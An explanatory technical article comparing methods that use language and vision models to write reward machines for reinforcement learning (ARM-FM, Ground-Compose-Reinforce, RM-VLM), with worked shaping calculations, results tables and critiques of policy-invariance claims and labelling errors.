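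Agents trained for 15 million steps on five tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as putting a puck on a shelf. In most of the tasks, agents trained with the automaton had a higher success rate than those trained with the sparse reward alone.

These comparisons show that breaking a task into rewarded steps helps a great deal, but they don't measure how good the language model's steps are, because no agent was trained with an automaton written by a person.

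### Transfer through descriptions

In earlier methods, an automaton state is only a name, so what an agent learns in $u_1$ of one machine is no use in $u_1$ of another. ARM-FM gives the policy an embedding (a list of numbers) of each state's description. Descriptions with similar meanings, such as "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key", have similar embeddings, so the policy can reuse much of what it learned for one on the other.

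Castanyer and colleagues tested this by training a single agent on up to ten grid tasks at once. With both the machine's rewards and the embeddings, the agent's success rate stayed high at ten tasks. With the embeddings alone, it fell quickly as they added tasks. The agent also struggled with the rewards alone, because it couldn't tell which step it was on. In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without further training. The third task's machine was new, but its steps resembled ones the agent had learned.

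### Corrections and a doubtful guarantee

People corrected the generated machines in three of the seven groups of tasks. In one key-and-door task, the first machine had no transition for dropping the key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms. On the robot tasks, the agent learned to grasp the object but not to move it to its destination, so a person changed the sizes of the rewards but kept the events.

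Castanyer and colleagues also state a proposition that the best policy for the machine's rewards is best for the original task if no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward is greater than everything the agent can collect before it. They write that their machines satisfy the proposition, but the published robot machine breaks the first condition. It gives 0.2 for getting near the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but letting go subtracts only 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state. Each round of approaching, grasping and releasing therefore earns 0.2. Without discounting or a time limit, fifteen rounds earn 3.0, while doing the task once earns 2.9. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would reduce the total reward for each round to zero.

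The machine for KeyCorridor, one of the harder grid tasks, breaks the second condition because its intermediate rewards add up to 0.55, which is more than its final reward of 0.5.

The conditions are also too weak. In the earlier corridor, a machine that gives 0.3 for the gem and 1 for the goal meets both conditions, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the detour past the gem is worth 1.029 and the direct route only 0.9.

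### Learning the detector from labelled examples

ARM-FM's detectors cannot process camera images. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on labelled trajectories to detect the propositions. The training data were 5,000 random trajectories on GeoGrid, an 8-by-8 grid with coloured circles and triangles, and 350 trajectories of a simulated robot arm steered by hand. A hand-written function supplied the labels, although people could label the trajectories instead. After training, the agent computes its own rewards for any reward machine that uses the same propositions.

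The agent also learns from the same recordings how close it is to each event. For every proposition, a network estimates the value of making it true and the value of making it false. The agent combines these estimates by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". GeoGrid has five propositions, so ten estimates cover all $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) logically different conditions on a transition.

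The minimum can be a large overestimate. If a red object and a circle are each one step away in opposite directions, the estimate for "red and circle" is high even if the only red circle is across the grid.

The potential of a product state combines the estimated value of triggering a transition with the value of the automaton state that the transition leads to. The table compares the average returns over five runs for this potential and for one that uses only the automaton state.

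| Task | Full potential | Automaton state only | No shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Robot: hold up the red box | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot: find and lift the green box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

On the grid, random moves often produce an event, so rewarding events is enough. But the robot almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box by chance, and only the potential that included distances helped it. The robot also learned to pick up three boxes one after another, although no recording showed anyone deliberately handling more than one.

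In their experiments, Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because this worked significantly better. Omitting it also removes the policy invariance guarantee, because gains and losses in potential no longer cancel after discounting.

### RM-VLM step by step

Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, remove the need for a labelled example at every step of the training data. Their method uses Gemma-4-31B, which can read both text and images, to write the machine and to label the pictures. It works as follows:

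1. The language model reads the descriptions of all the tasks in an environment and writes a shared list of propositions.
2. For each task, it writes one small reward machine per independent subgoal, and a program combines them.
3. The vision model looks at recorded images and answers a question about each proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?" Each question comes with one example image where the answer is yes and one where it is no.
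4. A small network learns to reproduce these labels, because querying the large model at every step would be too slow.
5. The agent keeps a belief over automaton states, as in Prob-IRM, and trains on rewards computed from it.

The belief update accounts for which labels are possible. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and the detector reports "red" but neither "circle" nor "triangle". Every object on the grid has a shape, so this report is suspect. If the detector catches 90 percent of true events and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises to only about 6 percent. If the detector reports "red" and "circle", it rises to 84 percent. The language model writes the rules about possible labels, but Parac and Ardon measure the detector's error rates on trajectories with known labels.

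The task reward at each step is the change in the total reward that the agent, given its belief, expects to have earned from the machine so far.

### The shaping term in numbers

RM-VLM adds a potential-based reward with two parts. Value iteration over the machine gives each automaton state a value, with a separate discount factor $\gamma_{RM}$:

$$v(u) = \max_{u \to u'} \gamma_{RM}\left[r + v(u')\right]$$

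Terminal states have a value of 0. The vision model then estimates $p$, how far the agent has come towards triggering a transition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It sees the images of an episode in random order, because vision models tend to give later images higher scores regardless of what they show. The potential is

$$\Phi(s,u) = \max_{u \to u'} \left[(1-p)\,v(u) + p\,\big(r + \gamma v(u')\big)\right]$$

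Parac and Ardon use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_{RM} = 0.9$. In the coffee task, this gives $v(u_1) = 0.9$ and $v(u_0) = 0.81$. Suppose the agent is 90 percent of the way to the coffee machine. Its potential is

$$0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.883$$

It then picks up the coffee, which puts it in $u_1$, 20 percent of the way to the office. The new potential is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.92$, so the pickup earns $0.99 \times 0.92 - 0.883 \approx 0.028$. Other steps work in the same way:

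| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the coffee, no progress | 0.851 | 0.851 | −0.009 |
| From 50 to 90 percent of the way | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.024 |
| Agent picks up the coffee | 0.883 | 0.92 | 0.028 |
| Agent delivers it, from 90 percent of the way | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |

The delivery also earns the task reward of 1, so the net reward is 0.01. The agent has already received most of the benefit through the potential.

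A simpler version of RM-VLM omits $p$ and uses $v(u)$ as the potential. The pickup then earns $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0.081$. This reward is positive only because the machine's discount factor is lower than 0.99. If both discount factors were 0.99, the values would be 0.99 and 0.9801, and the pickup would earn 0, as it did with Camacho and colleagues' potential.

### Does the shaping term leave the best policy unchanged?

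RM-VLM meets most of the conditions for policy invariance. The shaping formula uses the learner's own discount factor, and $\gamma_{RM}$ affects only the size of the potentials. The policy takes both the image and the belief as input. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added.

When the agent learns from recordings, the vision model estimates progress for all the images of an episode together. The same image can therefore get a different score in another episode, so the potential is not strictly a function of the state. The online version avoids this by training a small network to estimate progress from the image alone.

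At the end of an episode, the potential is zero if the agent is certain that it has reached a terminal state. If it is only 84 percent sure of a delivery and the rest of its belief is in $u_1$, the simpler version leaves a potential of $0.16 \times 0.9 = 0.144$.

Time limits are a bigger concern, because the published formulas don't reset the potential when time runs out. Suppose the agent has coffee and one step left. It can wait or try a move that delivers the coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks a decoration. In the original task, trying is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth nothing. With the simpler potential, both options subtract the current potential of 0.9, but waiting leaves the agent in $u_1$ and adds back $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$, so the agent waits.

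Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ proposed, would fix this. A learning algorithm would also fix it by treating the time limit as an interruption and counting the estimated value of the last state as if the episode had continued. Parac and Ardon don't say how their training code handles this.

### Results in three environments

Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM on GeoGrid, on a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, and in a 3D room where the agent picks up coloured boxes and balls. In the main experiments, the agent learned from recordings without acting in the environment. One of the three baselines imitated the recorded behaviour. The other two used the same vision model without a reward machine, one to score progress on the whole task and the other to judge whether the agent had finished it.

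The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. "Naive" means the agent treated every label as true, and "true labels" means it received perfect ones. For the repeated sequence, the numbers are completed rounds relative to those of the agent that had true labels.

| Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM, naive | RM-VLM | RM-VLM, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in order | 31 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
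| Grid: the same, repeatedly | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grid: all six objects, by colour | 0 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Grid: three colours, no triangles | 15 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Robot: close and lock both | 10 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 6 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, open window | 2 | 53 | 73 | 72 |
| Room: three boxes in order | 21 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
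| Room: all six objects, by colour | 25 | 71 | 74 | 74 |
| Room: three balls, no boxes | 18 | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| Room: ball, box, ball | 44 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

RM-VLM beat the baselines on every task, and with naive labels it still beat them on all but one. The gap is plausible because a picture of an agent beside a blue triangle doesn't show whether the agent has already visited a red one. The baselines had recurrent networks for memory in the grid and room environments, but their rewards came from a vision model that had to infer the history.

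The results are weaker evidence about exploration, because the recordings already contained the right events in the right order. The scripted agent that made them moved towards the next required object 70 percent of the time on the grid and 90 percent of the time in the room. Parac and Ardon also trained agents from scratch on GeoGrid, where RM-VLM did as well as Ground-Compose-Reinforce without using its true labels, but random exploration works fairly well on that grid.

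Adding the progress estimate $p$ made little difference to the final success rates. On GeoGrid, an accurate estimate sped up early learning, but errors in the vision model's estimates could lower the final result. On two of the four grid tasks, the estimate didn't help because taking the minimum for "and" made the agent seem closer to the next event than it was.

### What labelling errors cost

The vision model's labels were 99.6 percent accurate on the grid but much less reliable on the robot tasks. For "the window is fully open", 59 percent were correct, while always labeling it "no" would have been correct 64 percent of the time.

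The agent still opened the drawer and the window in 98 percent of episodes. Parac and Ardon attribute this to the belief and the structure of the machine. A false report of an open window can't complete the task until the machine has registered that the window is unlocked, and the vision model detects the locks well. This wasn't enough for closing and locking, where the agent has to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, and success was 53 percent, compared with 97 percent with true labels. A different learning algorithm raised it to 92 percent with the same labels, but did worse on both cube tasks.

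Parac and Ardon also added random errors to perfect labels on the grid. The table shows success rates in percent for visiting all six objects by colour. The middle column shows results for the simpler update used in Prob-IRM, which ignores the rules about possible labels.

| Labels flipped | Naive | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84 | 74 | 91 |
| 2% | 55 | 0 | 79 |
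| 5% | 16 | 0 | 52 |

The belief helps, but an error rate of 5 percent still halves the agent's success on a long task. The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate. When Parac and Ardon gave it an estimate of 10 percent instead of 5, it learned nothing.

### When the reward doesn't match the automaton

Labelling errors can make the agent's reward differ from what the automaton specifies, even when the automaton is correct. The agent may get credit for an event that didn't happen or a shaping reward that doesn't cancel. Researchers can measure the effect by training a second agent with true labels, as Parac and Ardon did.

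Generated code can also detect events incorrectly. In ARM-FM's UnlockToUnlock task, the agent must pass through two locked doors. The published function for "entered the goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, and a comment in the code calls this an "example check". If the room were somewhere else, the machine would register the event at the wrong time.

### When the automaton doesn't match the intention

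An automaton can also misrepresent what the person wanted. Perfect labels and a correct potential then make the agent better at the wrong task. The UnlockToUnlock machine ends either when the agent enters the goal room, for a reward of 0.3, or when it picks up a ball, for a reward of 1. If the ball is in the goal room, the machine always ends before the agent reaches it, so the agent can never earn the reward of 1.

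ARM-FM has a safeguard against such mistakes because the agent also receives the environment's own reward, which Castanyer and colleagues use to measure success. The critic model also checks the machine, and a person can read it to look for errors. For 1,000 generated grid tasks, Castanyer and colleagues used another language model to judge the machines and code, without human correction. It rated those from larger models correct more often, but it may make the same errors as the models it judges.

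The other two methods compare generated machines with what an expert wrote. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3, both now more than a year old, careful descriptions of four grid tasks and checked the results by hand. Both models produced correct machines in all five attempts at each of three tasks. On the fourth, which needs about ten states, o3 was correct every time, while every GPT-4o machine had just one wrong transition.

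Parac and Ardon generated 120 machines for their 12 tasks. A program compared each with an expert's version by checking which sequences of up to 15 labels completed the task, and 114 matched. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied at once. A program can detect such errors without any information about the task. With the expert's propositions, all 120 matched. For three of the robot tasks, every attempt to write one large machine instead of several small ones failed.

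These figures don't show what happens when an agent trains on a faulty machine, because Parac and Ardon trained all their policies with the expert's propositions and machines. The language model also had a lot of help from its prompts, which listed the physical rules of each environment and in some cases clarified what the task meant. For example, "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box" leaves unclear whether the agent may pick up a ball in between. The prompt for that environment includes a rule that, if a task specifies a strict order, any other pickup should count as a failure.

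Propositions can be ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language specifies precisely how propositions combine but not what each one means. A person might consider a half-open window open, so RM-VLM's question to the vision model has to specify that half-open does not count as open.

An automaton that matches its prompt exactly can still be wrong if the prompt is wrong. Li and colleagues' list of tasks gives the order for one task as red, blue, green, but the prompt for that task gives it as red, green, blue. Both language models passed the test on this task because the test compared their automata with the prompt.
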